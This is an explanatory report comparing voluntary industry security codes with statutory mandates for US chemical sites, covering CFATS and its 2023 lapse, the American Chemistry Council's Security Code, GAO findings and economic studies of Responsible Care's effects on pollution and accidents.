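# Voluntary security codes and statutory mandates for hazardous materials

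## What separates a voluntary security code from a statutory mandate?

Chemical plants, hospitals, water works and laboratories keep substances that could kill or injure large numbers of people if released or stolen. Two kinds of rule protect these stocks. A voluntary code is a standard that companies or their industry association adopt without legal compulsion. A statutory mandate is a duty, set by a law or by an agency under a law, that a public authority can enforce. The United States has tried both in its chemical industry. Chemical sites followed mainly voluntary codes until 2007, when the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) imposed a federal mandate on high-risk sites. That mandate ended in July 2023, and those sites have since returned to voluntary measures. AI developers now work under a similar mix of published promises and new statutes, so the chemical industry's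 experience is relevant to them too.

### Security and safety

A hazardous material is a chemical, radioactive or biological substance that can cause mass harm if released, stolen or misused. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), list release, theft and diversion, and sabotage and contamination among their main security issues. Diversion means that material bought or shipped for a legitimate purpose reaches someone who has a different purpose. According to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimated that about 45,000 US facilities produced, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023.

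Security is protection against deliberate theft, diversion or attack, while safety is protection against accidents. A toxic cloud does the same damage whether an accident or an attack released it, and many precautions serve both purposes. A site that keeps less of a dangerous chemical, for example, has less to spill and less to steal. But planning for accidents differs from planning for attacks. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) models an accident, it assumes the loss of the single largest container. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2006) explains that DHS, when ranking sites for deliberate attack, assumed the loss of everything on the premises.

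Publishing what a site stores can improve safety but weaken security. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act requires owners who hold certain extremely hazardous chemicals above set quantities to send an inventory to state and local emergency officials every year. Firefighters and neighbours are safer for knowing what is in the building, but a thief can use the same list to find a target. CFATS instead created a protected class of information about sites' vulnerabilities. Under the penalty policy of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme, mishandling that information was itself a violation. Neither law is mistaken, but a rule-maker who wants both kinds of protection has to decide who may see the list.

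### Five degrees of bindingness

The line between voluntary and mandatory security rules is not always sharp. GAO interviewed all 16 associations on the chemical industry's coordinating council for its 2006 report, and their rules ranged from suggestions to requirements close to regulation.

Advice is the least binding kind of security measure. The Compressed Gas Association only gave its 138 member companies guidance on site and transport security. The Fertilizer Institute wrote a full Security Code of Management Practices, with priority tiers and timelines, but only recommended it to its roughly 190 members, so a measure called a "code" may still be only advice. Government programmes can be advisory too. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021) compares nine federal programmes and lists enforcement of the pipeline security programme only as "Voluntary", while the other eight carry penalties of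 some kind.

As a condition of membership, the Chlorine Institute required an executive of every member company to sign a pledge to meet nine safety and security requirements. It did not require companies to take any steps to verify compliance, so membership depended on making the pledge rather than on showing that the company had kept it.

Three industry associations made security work a condition of membership. Members had to assess their vulnerabilities, carry out a plan to reduce them and have a third party confirm the work. The associations were the American Chemistry Council (ACC), which represents large manufacturers; the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association (SOCMA), whose members are mostly small; and the National Association of Chemical Distributors, which had expelled 20 companies that failed to comply and pass verification.

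A regulator can also recognise a voluntary code as a way to meet a legal duty. The Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002 requires certain waterfront sites to have a security plan, and the Coast Guard accepted the American Chemistry Council's (ACC) Security Code as an alternative way to comply. The code remained a private text, but a waterfront site that relied on it and then ignored it would have failed to meet a federal requirement. The ACC's promotional summary, *Responsible Care Security Code*, uses the word more loosely when it describes the code as "recognized" by local, state and federal governments as a model programme, since that kind of recognition creates no legal duty.

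A statute with inspection and penalties is the most binding arrangement. Under the maritime law, for example, Coast Guard officers inspect sites, and a site without an approved plan may not operate. Some mandates were already in force during the years that people call voluntary. By October 2006, the Coast Guard had approved plans for 238 chemical sites, Maryland required security measures at many plants, and Baltimore could suspend an operating permit. Baldauf (2007), in *Chemical industry security voluntary or mandatory approach?*, slightly overstates the case in writing that federal policy relied "entirely" on voluntary action by industry until that month, but the description holds for most chemical sites.

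A statute can also require less outside checking than a voluntary code. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and certify to the EPA that they have done so, and it carries civil penalties. But EPA officials told GAO that they do not review the assessments or independently verify the security measures. The chemical distributors' trade association, which had no legal power, sent an auditor to each member every three years.

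### Why "mandatory for members" is still voluntary

The American Chemistry Council describes its Security Code as "mandatory for all ACC regular members" and for the partner companies in Responsible Care, the industry's wider programme on environment, health and safety. The trade press quickly adopted the word, as in Bulk Transporter's headline *Enhanced security activities mandatory for ACC members* (2002). The word is accurate within the association, because a member that ignores the code breaks a rule and can lose its membership.

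A voluntary code binds only members of the association that adopts it, and a company can resign or never join. Most sites with dangerous chemicals belonged to companies that had not joined the American Chemistry Council (ACC). According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2003), ACC members owned or operated about 1,000 of the 15,000 facilities covered by the EPA's accident-prevention rules, or roughly 7 percent. Expelling a company for breaking the code frees it from the code and leaves its chemicals where they were.

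A trade association can also relax its code without a vote in a legislature. SOCMA adopted the ACC's code in December 2002, then replaced the requirement to follow Responsible Care with its own programme in October 2005. The new programme kept the vulnerability assessments but required outside verification only from sites under the EPA's accident-prevention rules. The change may have been sensible for small firms, but it lightened the duties of companies that had done nothing differently.

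Jennifer Nash, in a chapter on the environmental codes of US trade associations, traces such codes to industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Associations in these industries have a reason to police their members, because a bad reputation hurts every firm in the trade, careful or careless, and repairing it helps them all. Nash also points out that firms can enjoy many of an association's collective benefits without joining it. Under a code, this becomes free riding, in which a company gains from the good name that others' efforts earn and pays none of the cost. The problem can be worse outside the United States. According to the study *Voluntary Codes*, many countries' chemical industry associations did not require members to adopt Responsible Care.

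### Four tests, and one warehouse

Because the labels "voluntary" and "statutory" are misleading, it helps to compare rules on four points: coverage (whom the rule binds), content (what it requires them to do), verification (who checks compliance), and consequence (what happens after a breach).

A warehouse that stores and repackages industrial chemicals for other businesses can serve as an example, first under a code like the distributors' 2006 code, then under CFATS as it stood before it ended.

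The code covers a facility only if its owner chooses to join, while the law covers it based on the chemicals it holds. A competitor that stores identical drums but hasn't joined has no obligations under the code. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (2021), says that the Secretary of Homeland Security "shall" require a screening survey from each site of interest, meaning one that holds a listed chemical above a threshold quantity. In 2021 about 48,000 facilities had to report, and DHS judged only around 3,400 of them, or about 7 percent, to be high-risk. The match with the ACC's 7 percent is a coincidence, since DHS selected facilities by risk and the ACC's group is based on membership. If DHS judged the warehouse to be low-risk, the law required little beyond the survey, and the code would have required more.

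The code and the law are fairly similar in content. The code requires the owner to run a security programme, assess vulnerabilities, look into the security of the hauliers it hires and check that customers are buying chemicals for a proper use. CFATS set 18 performance standards, on matters such as fencing, access, cyber security and training, and required the owner to write a plan to meet them. Both leave much of the method to the owner. CFATS also required high-risk sites to have staff with access to restricted areas vetted for terrorist ties. A code could ask for ordinary background checks but could not provide this vetting, because only the government holds the watchlist.

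Under the code, a firm designated by the association carries out verification every three years. Under the law, a federal inspector visited before DHS approved the plan and was then supposed to return every two years. The frequencies are similar, but the inspectors' authority differs. CISA's *CFATS Enforcement* cites a power to "enter, inspect, and audit" a site's property, equipment, operations and records, which an owner could not escape by leaving an association. The results also went to a public authority, which could compare one site with another. Nobody could do that for the whole industry under the voluntary system. GAO found in 2003 that no agency monitored the extent to which chemical sites had implemented security measures.

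The two rules differ most in what happens to an owner who breaks them. The worst the association can do is expel the warehouse, and the owner would then lose a credential and perhaps some customers. Under the law, DHS first ordered the site to comply by a date no more than 180 days away. If the owner still did not comply, or kept committing violations, the Secretary could impose a civil penalty, order the site to stop operating, or both, according to FindLaw's reprint of the enforcement section.

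### Three kinds of gap

A code that nobody enforces lacks both verification and consequences for noncompliance. The clearest example in GAO's survey is the Chlorine Institute's agreement. Every member signed it, but nobody checks whether they meet its nine requirements. Such a code may still work if members comply out of prudence or fear of their insurers, but an outsider cannot tell which members have complied.

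A law leaves gaps in its coverage when it exempts whole classes of sites, materials or companies. Unlike a threshold, an exemption applies regardless of size or quantity. The definitions in the U.S. Code (2021) excluded public water systems, wastewater works and sites regulated under the maritime security law, among others, from CFATS. An excluded site did not have to complete the screening survey even if it held a listed chemical above the threshold.

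Whether an exemption leaves a gap depends on which other rules apply. In 2021, GAO compared the federal programmes and found that the maritime programme had counterparts to all 18 CFATS standards, so excluding waterfront plants from CFATS left little gap. The drinking-water law had counterparts to 10, which is a reason to assess possible gaps at water sites, though the EPA disagreed with GAO's recommendation to do so. GAO compared requirements on paper and made no finding about how well any programme worked.

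A mandate can fail all four tests at once if it lapses, meaning that the legislature does not renew its authority. Congress had written an end date into the CFATS statute, 27 July 2023 according to a note in the U.S. Code (2023). The House passed an extension, but the Senate blocked a motion to consider it on 26 July, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). CISA, which dates the expiry to 28 July, told about 3,300 high-risk sites that the regulation no longer bound them, in a notice quoted in Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. The lapse took the standards from the strongest degree of bindingness to the weakest without changing their wording. In August 2026 eCFR's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* still displayed them as part of the federal code, but CISA could no longer require anyone to follow them. CISA's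 *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* carries a notice that it "encourages facilities to maintain security measures".

A voluntary code that isn't enforced needs an auditor and a penalty that members fear. Closing an exemption in a statute requires an amendment or a second law that covers the same ground, and restoring a lapsed statute requires a vote. Voluntary codes have one advantage, which is that no legislature can let them expire. The American Chemistry Council's code was in place before the federal Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) began and outlasted them.

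After the attacks of September 2001, no U.S. federal law explicitly required chemical sites to protect themselves against terrorism. The ACC adopted its Security Code in June 2002. Congress authorised a mandate in October 2006, and the CFATS rules took effect on 8 June 2007, according to a U.S. House of Representatives report. That authority expired in July 2023. In September 2026, GAO reported that owners of high-risk sites were deciding their own security needs, with help from a federal advisory programme that had lost most of its on-site assessments.

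## What did the US chemical industry's own security code require, and whom did it reach?

After the attacks of September 2001, the American Chemistry Council (ACC) acted without waiting for Congress. That October it issued site security guidelines with the Chlorine Institute and SOCMA, the association of smaller manufacturers. On 5 June 2002 it adopted the Security Code as an addition to its Responsible Care programme. Some trade articles wrongly date the Code to 1988, the year Responsible Care began in the United States.

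The American Chemistry Council's *Implementation Guide for Responsible Care® Security Code of Management Practices* (2002) appeared a month later and takes plant managers through 13 practices. Several of them, such as leadership commitment and continuous improvement, would fit almost any management system. For a single chemical site, the five main requirements were to rank the site, assess its vulnerabilities, plan security measures, put them in place by a deadline, and have an outsider confirm that they were in place.

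### From ranking to deadline

Companies ranked their sites first, because they could not assess them all at once. ACC's screening tool combined three factors: how difficult an attack would be given the existing security, how badly it would hurt people nearby, and how attractive the site was as a target. The guide suggests that managers score each factor from 1 to 4 for every process under the EPA's accident-prevention rules, add the three scores, and give the site the highest total among its processes. Companies then placed each site in one of four tiers, with Tier 4 for sites where they expected no off-site consequences from a release, a theft or a contaminated product.

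For the vulnerability assessment, a team looked at the chemicals on site and the existing protection, worked through hypothetical attacks, and listed measures that would detect or delay an attack or reduce the harm. The Code required companies to use the method from Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research centre, the one from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineers' research body, or another that the Center had judged equivalent. Tier 4 sites could do a shorter assessment.

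The Code was much looser about what a company did with the results. It called for measures "commensurate with risks" and let the company choose them. These could include barriers and cameras, a change in the production process, or a switch to a less dangerous material. No outsider had to approve the plan, and the Code set no minimum that every site had to meet.

The dates were firm, and they depended on the tier.

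| Tier | Finish assessment by | Finish security measures by | Finish outside verification by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest risk) | 31 December 2002 | 31 December 2003 | 31 March 2004 (printed as 2003) |
| 2 | 30 June 2003 | 30 June 2004 | 30 September 2004 |
| 3 | 31 December 2003 | 31 December 2004 | 31 March 2005 |
| 4 | 31 December 2003 (shorter version) | 31 December 2004 | Not required |

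The guide gives March 2003 as the verification date for Tier 1, nine months before the measures were due. This looks like a misprint, since the guide elsewhere allows three months for verification after the measures are in place. The rest of the Code, including cyber security and the security of suppliers and hauliers, had to be in place by 30 June 2005.

### What the verifier checked

The verifier confirmed only that the physical measures the company had chosen were in place. If a company's assessment led it to promise a new gate and six cameras, the verifier visited the site and checked that they were there. The verifier had no duty to notice if the assessment had overlooked a whole side of the plant. The American Chemistry Council states that the Code does not contemplate verifiers deciding for themselves which measures a site needs.

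The check also happened only once, so measures that a company added later needed no verification. It did not cover cyber security, the supply chain or changes in the production process. The company chose the verifier, who could be a firefighter, police officer, insurance auditor or security consultant and did not have to sign anything. The company itself recorded who had come, when, and what they had broadly concluded.

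ACC designed it this way because a fire chief can see whether a camera exists but probably can't judge a redesigned chemical process, and because companies did not want outsiders handling their trade secrets. ACC also warned companies to be very cautious about using a verifier whom they were already paying for other services. Responsible Care later began to require periodic independent audits of each member's management system. GAO reported in 2006 that these audits covered security programmes and whether companies had corrected the problems they found. The audits were broader than a check for installed equipment, but they still examined how a company managed security, and a well-managed programme can rest on a poor vulnerability assessment.

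The requirement for outside verification seems to have become weaker since. The American Chemistry Council's *Security Code*, a one-page summary of the version updated in 2021, lists ten practices instead of 13. One is verification "through testing, auditing, third-party review, or other means", which on its face would let a company check itself.

### What happened to a member that failed

ACC's most severe sanction was expulsion, but GAO found in 2003 that it had no enforcement mechanism to ensure that members complied. Members submitted progress reports, which ACC did not verify. ACC officials said that, as of April 2002, they had not expelled any company for failing to comply with Responsible Care. The Security Code did not yet exist, so this is evidence only of how ACC enforced the older programme.

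ACC officials told GAO for its 2006 report that some members had quit over the previous few years because of the cost of Responsible Care. Expulsion is a weak threat to a company that already doubts whether membership is worth the money, and a stricter code would presumably have driven out more members.

ACC's figures suggest that the companies that remained members mostly complied with the Code. ACC reported that all of its roughly 2,000 sites had completed their assessments by May 2004. By October 2005, 95 percent of its 135 member companies had submitted a statement, signed by an executive, that they had a management system covering the whole Code. The remaining companies, about seven, were three months late. Members reported these figures to their own association, and the signed statements addressed whether a management system existed, not how good the physical security was.

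### Seven percent of sites

ACC members ran only about 7 percent of the roughly 15,000 sites under the EPA's accident-prevention rules. ACC told GAO that its members accounted for nearly 90 percent of basic industrial chemical production. But an EPA official told GAO in 2003 that the largest quantities of the most dangerous chemicals were at sites that use chemicals rather than make them. Chemical manufacturers ran only 18 percent of the individual processes under the EPA's rules, while farming, farm supply, fertiliser and pesticide businesses ran 31 percent, and water and wastewater works another 18 percent. A manufacturers' code would have missed most of these processes even if every manufacturer in the country had joined.

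About 90 ACC partner companies, mostly in transport, also agreed to follow Responsible Care codes, though GAO could not tell to what extent they all did. The chemical distributors' association estimated that at least 350 of its members' sites fell under the EPA's rules, and SOCMA's members ran about 300 sites. Even if all of SOCMA's sites fell under those rules and no site belonged to two associations, the three associations that required outside verification would together account for about 1,650 sites, or 11 percent of the total.

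Beyond those three, coverage was uneven. Farm suppliers had their own inspection scheme, and by April 2005 its inspectors had made about 2,000 visits and found a security plan on file at 98 percent of the sites. According to GAO, they did not check whether the sites had carried out their plans. About 2,000 sites under the EPA's rules used ammonia for refrigeration, and that industry's trade association set no security requirements.

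The share of dangerous sites covered by a voluntary code matters more than the share of all sites. By 2006 DHS had listed about 3,400 high-priority sites where a worst-case release could affect more than 1,000 people, including 272 where it could affect more than 50,000. (The list of high-risk sites under the later federal mandate was about the same length, but DHS compiled it differently.) GAO gave no figure for how many of the 3,400 were outside a voluntary code. DHS had never estimated participation, and it did not know how many sites under the EPA's rules belonged to members of the industry associations.

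Membership numbers give a rough minimum for the share of high-priority sites outside the codes. DHS drew its list of 3,400 such sites from the EPA's database, where ACC members had about 1,000 sites. Even if all of those were on the list, about 2,400 of the 3,400, or 70 percent, belonged to companies outside ACC. If all the distributors' and SOCMA members' sites were on it too, about half the list would still fall outside the three codes that required outside verification. The true proportion was probably higher, since many members' sites would not have made the list.

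### Why nobody knew how secure the plants were

GAO concluded in 2003 that the extent of the industry's security preparedness was unknown, and it reached much the same conclusion in 2006. In 1999, Congress had ordered the Department of Justice to study the question. The department visited 11 plants and delivered an interim report nearly two years late. Its final report was due in August 2002, but Congress still had not received it by GAO's 2006 review. EPA staff visited about 30 high-risk sites to discuss security, but only where the owners agreed to meet them.

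For its 2003 report, GAO picked 27 high-risk sites and gave the list to ACC, which found eight willing to host a visit. GAO visited six of them and one other plant that it contacted independently. The ACC plants were on schedule with the Code, and GAO saw new fences, more guards and better control of who came in. This is good evidence that the Code changed something at those plants, but weak evidence about the 19 that did not volunteer, and weaker still about plants whose owners had never joined an association.

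In a 2004 union survey of workers at 189 chemical sites, only 44 percent of respondents thought their companies' efforts to prevent an attack were effective. According to press accounts, reporters and activists also got into chemical plants every year from 2001 to 2005, including some that belonged to ACC members. Neither the survey nor the press accounts are a proper measure of security across the industry, but no proper measure existed.

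The Homeland Security Act of 2002 made DHS responsible for assessing the vulnerability of critical sites and coordinating with their owners, but gave it almost no new authority to regulate them. GAO found that DHS could not enter most chemical companies' sites without permission, or require those companies to assess their vulnerabilities or fix anything. DHS was developing a risk assessment for companies to fill in voluntarily, but some company officials said they would be reluctant to do so because of the work involved and because they doubted that DHS could keep the answers secret.

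The EPA may have had a way to regulate security without a new law. The Clean Air Act requires owners to prevent accidental releases, which it defines as unanticipated emissions, and a release caused by a terrorist attack is arguably unanticipated. In 2003 GAO thought this interpretation was reasonable, but agreed with the EPA that companies could challenge it because an attack is deliberate. The Department of Justice also worried that the Act would not keep vulnerability assessments from people who might misuse them. The EPA chose not to take the legal risk and preferred that Congress pass a specific law.

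### The Coast Guard's 238 sites and DHS's 38 visits

GAO's 2006 report allows a small comparison between mandatory and voluntary oversight, although GAO did not make the comparison itself. Under the maritime security law, the Coast Guard had approved plans for its 238 waterside chemical sites, inspected every one of them, and intended to return each year. DHS, the Coast Guard's parent department, had used its general powers to make 38 assistance visits to chemical sites by June 2005, all of which depended on the owner's cooperation.

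The two groups are not strictly comparable. The maritime law determined which sites the Coast Guard had to deal with, while DHS chose sites for reasons such as the damage an attack could do, a major public event nearby or a request from the owner, and planned further visits according to need. Coast Guard officers inspected for compliance, whereas DHS teams spent a day or two advising the owner. The Coast Guard also had inspectors around the country when DHS was only starting to build a field staff. DHS had made 63 separate visits to help owners and local police secure the areas around chemical plants, so the figure of 38 understates its contact with the industry.

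The numbers are somewhat uncertain. GAO also cites Senate testimony that put the Coast Guard's total at 300, and ACC reported that about 270 of its own members' sites were subject to the maritime law. Whichever count is right, ACC members evidently made up a large part of the waterside sites. Since the Coast Guard accepted the Security Code as a way to comply with the maritime law, many of the sites it inspected may already have been following the code.

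So the comparison cannot show that waterside plants were better protected than inland ones. The Coast Guard could account for every site on its list because it did not need an owner's permission to enter. Neither DHS nor ACC could do that for DHS's 3,400 high-priority sites.

### The industry's case, and why it asked for a law

The best argument for the voluntary approach was its speed. ACC's members finished ranking their sites within nine months of the attacks, and their highest-risk plants were due to have new security measures by the end of 2003. Members of Congress introduced bills on chemical security in every Congress from 2001 to 2005, but none had become law when GAO reported in January 2006.

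The American Chemistry Council also estimated that its members had spent $2 billion on security since September 2001, or about $1 million per site. It now puts the total since 2001 at more than $27 billion, including over $2 billion in 2023 alone. Both totals are the association's own. Sums that large are evidence of effort and hard to dismiss as public relations, but they don't measure how much protection the money bought.

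ACC nevertheless supported federal legislation, telling GAO that all of the nation's chemical facilities should have to take the steps its members were taking. A law would end free riding by making competitors outside the association pay for security too. A representative of a chemical workers' union told Congress that responsible companies should not suffer an economic disadvantage for spending on security. Industry officials had also told GAO in 2003 that if some sites did nothing, the public might lose faith in voluntary efforts altogether.

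State action was another reason. Maryland and New York had passed chemical security laws, New Jersey was pressing its plants to adopt best practices, and other states were developing programmes. Officials from three associations said they would rather have the federal government take the lead than deal with different rules in each state.

ACC, SOCMA and the distributors asked Congress for a law that would treat compliance with their codes as equivalent to compliance with federal rules, as the Coast Guard had done. Most industry officials opposed any requirement to switch to safer chemicals or processes, which they regarded as a matter of safety rather than security. Every industry representative whom GAO asked about the EPA opposed giving it a prominent role.

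Two of the bills then before Congress differed so much on these details that a chemical company could sincerely support "federal legislation" and still oppose the second. H.R. 1562 would have put DHS in charge and required it to endorse any industry standard it found substantially equivalent, and it had no provision on safer technologies. H.R. 2237 would have put the EPA in charge, given no credit for industry codes, and required companies to explain why they had not adopted the safer designs they had considered.

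ACC did not represent the views of the whole industry either. Half of the 16 associations that GAO interviewed favoured new federal authority. Most of the 20 companies it contacted thought a law unnecessary or were undecided, but GAO did not treat them as a representative sample. The refiners' association feared that companies would share less information with DHS once it became their regulator. DHS had concluded by then that voluntary efforts alone would not secure the whole sector, and GAO recommended that Congress consider giving DHS the power to require assessments and improvements at high-risk sites and to enforce those requirements.

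## Do companies that join a voluntary code perform better?

Economists have repeatedly tested Responsible Care, the programme to which the Security Code belongs. They could compare members with other companies because US plants report their toxic releases to the EPA and their serious accidents to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, whether or not the owner belongs to the American Chemistry Council (ACC). Members did not cut pollution faster than other chemical companies, and they may have cut it more slowly. The results on accidents are mixed. Membership may have prevented accidents in the programme's first decade, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

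### Slower progress on pollution

King and Lenox published the first large test, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, in 2000. They compared members of the ACC, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, with chemical companies outside it, using reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but members owned about a third of the plants.

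King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because some chemicals are far more toxic than others. They also estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit that year, because large plants emit more than small ones. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, and a firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. A firm improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

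On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members after 1990. The difference was 0.045 points a year, about a ninth of a standard deviation in firms' annual improvement. King and Lenox then ran a stricter model that controls for any permanent difference between firms. The estimated gap grew, but so did its uncertainty, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. The stricter model estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox therefore called the finding that members did worse "weakly supported", and were more confident that membership had not helped.

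A second comparison, of total toxicity-weighted emissions before and after 1990, gave a clearer result. In the basic company-level model, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points once Responsible Care began, while members' rose by only about 2. The gap was significant in all four versions of the model. The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so both groups were getting cleaner. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mainly by drawing outside attention to the companies that had not joined.

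The models explained little of the variation between firms, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

### Correcting for who joins

A bigger difficulty is that companies choose whether to join. A plain comparison makes the code look worse than it is if firms with old, dirty plants join to learn from others, and better than it is if firms that were going to clean up anyway join for the publicity. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that King and Lenox's main model does not correct for this, and that nobody can know in advance whether the error makes the code look better or worse. They also distrust some of the earlier study's data on plant output. Plants had to report this year's production as a ratio of last year's, and a plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might write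 0.8, 8 or 80.

The economists therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but have no direct effect on the plant under study. Suppose, in their example, that local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do part of the work anyway. If Dow joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. A change in the Louisiana plant's pollution is then more likely to come from the programme than from events in New Jersey. Single-plant firms have no other plants to use in this way, so the economists relied on other factors, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

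The published version of the study (2013) covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average, compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of reductions. Pollution intensity, which adjusts for the scale of a plant's operations, rose by 15.1 percent.

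The method assumes that Dow's engineers do not apply what they learn in New Jersey to the plant in Louisiana, which is a strong assumption about a large company. If they did, the Louisiana plant would get cleaner for reasons unrelated to the code. That would tend to make Responsible Care look more effective than it is, so it cannot easily explain such an unfavorable result.

### Fewer accidents, perhaps

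In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on accidents. They matched OSHA's accident records to 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, again from 1988 to 2001, and found 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three or more in hospital.

Before any correction, members had such accidents more often than other companies, in 1.59 percent of plant-years (one plant observed for one year) against 1.12 percent. After correcting for which companies join, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme and had 1.32 with it, a fall of 2.99, or 69 percent.

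The reversal depends heavily on one instrument, the share of a firm's toxic releases that consists of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules forced firms to cut those pollutants anyway, so Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that firms with a higher share could join Responsible Care at little extra cost, and in their data such firms were more likely to be members. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, used the same variable but expected the opposite, reasoning that firms already paying for compulsory controls would not want to pay for a voluntary programme too. These contradictory accounts of why firms respond to the instrument are a concern, although an instrument can work whether it raises or lowers membership.

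The size of the effect is also doubtful. It is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than most researchers like, and the estimated fall in fatal accidents is not significant. When the economists matched each member plant with similar non-member plants, the estimated effect shrank from 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants to 0.66 fewer. The smaller figure would be a cut of about 30 percent relative to members' actual accident rate.

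Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's estimates are also inconsistent. They estimate that without the programme, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year, but 6.70 of the accidents most relevant to the code, such as fires, leaks and explosions. The second figure should not be larger, because it covers only a subset of the accidents in the first. The two figures come from separate models with wide margins of error, so the inconsistency does not refute the finding that accidents fell, but it does make the 69 percent figure unreliable.

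Any early benefit seems to have faded. Li and colleagues ran a similar model on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme may have helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

### Cover, slackening and free riding

Economists usually give three explanations for why a company that has promised to improve would do no better, or even worse. The studies of Responsible Care offer some evidence for each.

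Adverse selection means that the companies with the worst records have the most to gain from joining. They can use membership as cover because outsiders can see it more easily than they can see pollution. King and Lenox found that in 1990 members were more likely than other firms to pollute heavily for their size and branch of the industry, and to work in dirtier branches. But members were also larger and better known. (King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students which companies they recognised.) Well-known companies have their own reasons to protect the industry's reputation, so the members included both firms seeking cover and firms with a reputation to lose. King and Lenox found little sign that this mix changed between 1991 and 1996.

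Moral hazard is a change in behaviour after joining. Regulators and neighbours may press a member firm less, and the firm can reduce its efforts as long as nobody checks. Its plants then pollute more than they would have outside the programme. Adverse selection, by contrast, could make members look bad even if the code had no effect on anyone. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to control for selection and still found higher pollution, which suggests moral hazard.

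A cruder test suggests that some members did little to keep their promises. Responsible Care required members to make their environmental and safety policies public. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about those policies. According to Li and colleagues, 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those, about 19 plants, answered all nine questions. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

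Free riding arises because chemical companies share a reputation. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, the public made little distinction between Union Carbide and other chemical companies. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one US chemical firm did more harm to other firms after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up a body to regulate itself. Companies also share the benefit of avoiding new regulation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, reports that this was among the ACC's reasons for creating Responsible Care, along with the argument that self-regulation could cut pollution more cheaply than government rules. A member that makes little effort can enjoy these benefits as easily as a company that never joined.

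In Barnett and King's study, one firm's accident may have done less damage to the others because outsiders correctly believed that members had become safer, or because the code improved the industry's image more than its conduct. King and Lenox worried about the second possibility. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch need the fish to survive, but a trade association that wants a better reputation can try to change public opinion without reducing pollution.

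### How large a penalty has to be

A firm has a financial reason to keep a costly promise only if it saves more than it spends. In a hypothetical case, a security or safety upgrade costs a firm $1 million and prevents $3 million in harm to society, including $400,000 to the firm itself. The firm would lose $600,000 by upgrading, even though the benefit to society is three times the cost.

A penalty can close the gap, but the firm will discount it by the chance of getting caught. If *p* is the chance that an inspector catches a firm without the upgrade, and *F* is the fine, the expected penalty is *p* × *F*. The firm upgrades only if

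*p* × *F* > 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

If inspectors visit half the sites and notice every missing upgrade, the fine must exceed 1.2. If they visit one site in ten, it must exceed 6. If they visit half the sites but notice only half the missing upgrades, *p* is one in four, and the fine must exceed 2.4.

A voluntary code can also penalize a member by expelling it, and *F* is then the value of membership to the firm. Suppose membership is worth 0.5 in reputation and business. The firm would not upgrade even if expulsion were certain, because it would lose 0.5 by being expelled and 0.6 by upgrading. Expulsion was also far from certain, since the association had never expelled a member for falling short. King and Lenox quote a board member who described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

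The calculation leaves out pride, embarrassment and professional habit, which can matter a lot. Chief executives had to sign annual reports on their firms' performance, and leading companies pressed laggards at regional meetings. In the example, this peer pressure is a small extra penalty that might close a gap of 0.1 but could not close one of 0.6.

This may be why the same programme seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. An explosion destroys the firm's own property, injures its staff and raises its insurance costs, so the firm keeps a large part of the benefit of preventing one. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran add that better management attention can prevent accidents fairly cheaply, and that workers have strong reasons to cooperate. Cutting toxic releases often means rebuilding a process or buying treatment equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the pollutants,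 so a firm could save little by cutting them. On this account, a code works when it encourages companies to do something that was already nearly in their interest. The explanation is plausible, but the economists offered it after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

Penalties from a public authority seem to change behaviour, though modestly. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (1989) used injury and inspection data from 6,842 manufacturing plants between 1979 and 1985. It found that a 10 percent increase in OSHA inspections that led to penalties predicted a 2 percent fall in accidents. The study covered workplace safety in general, not chemical security, and did not compare OSHA with a voluntary code.

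### Outside auditors after 2005

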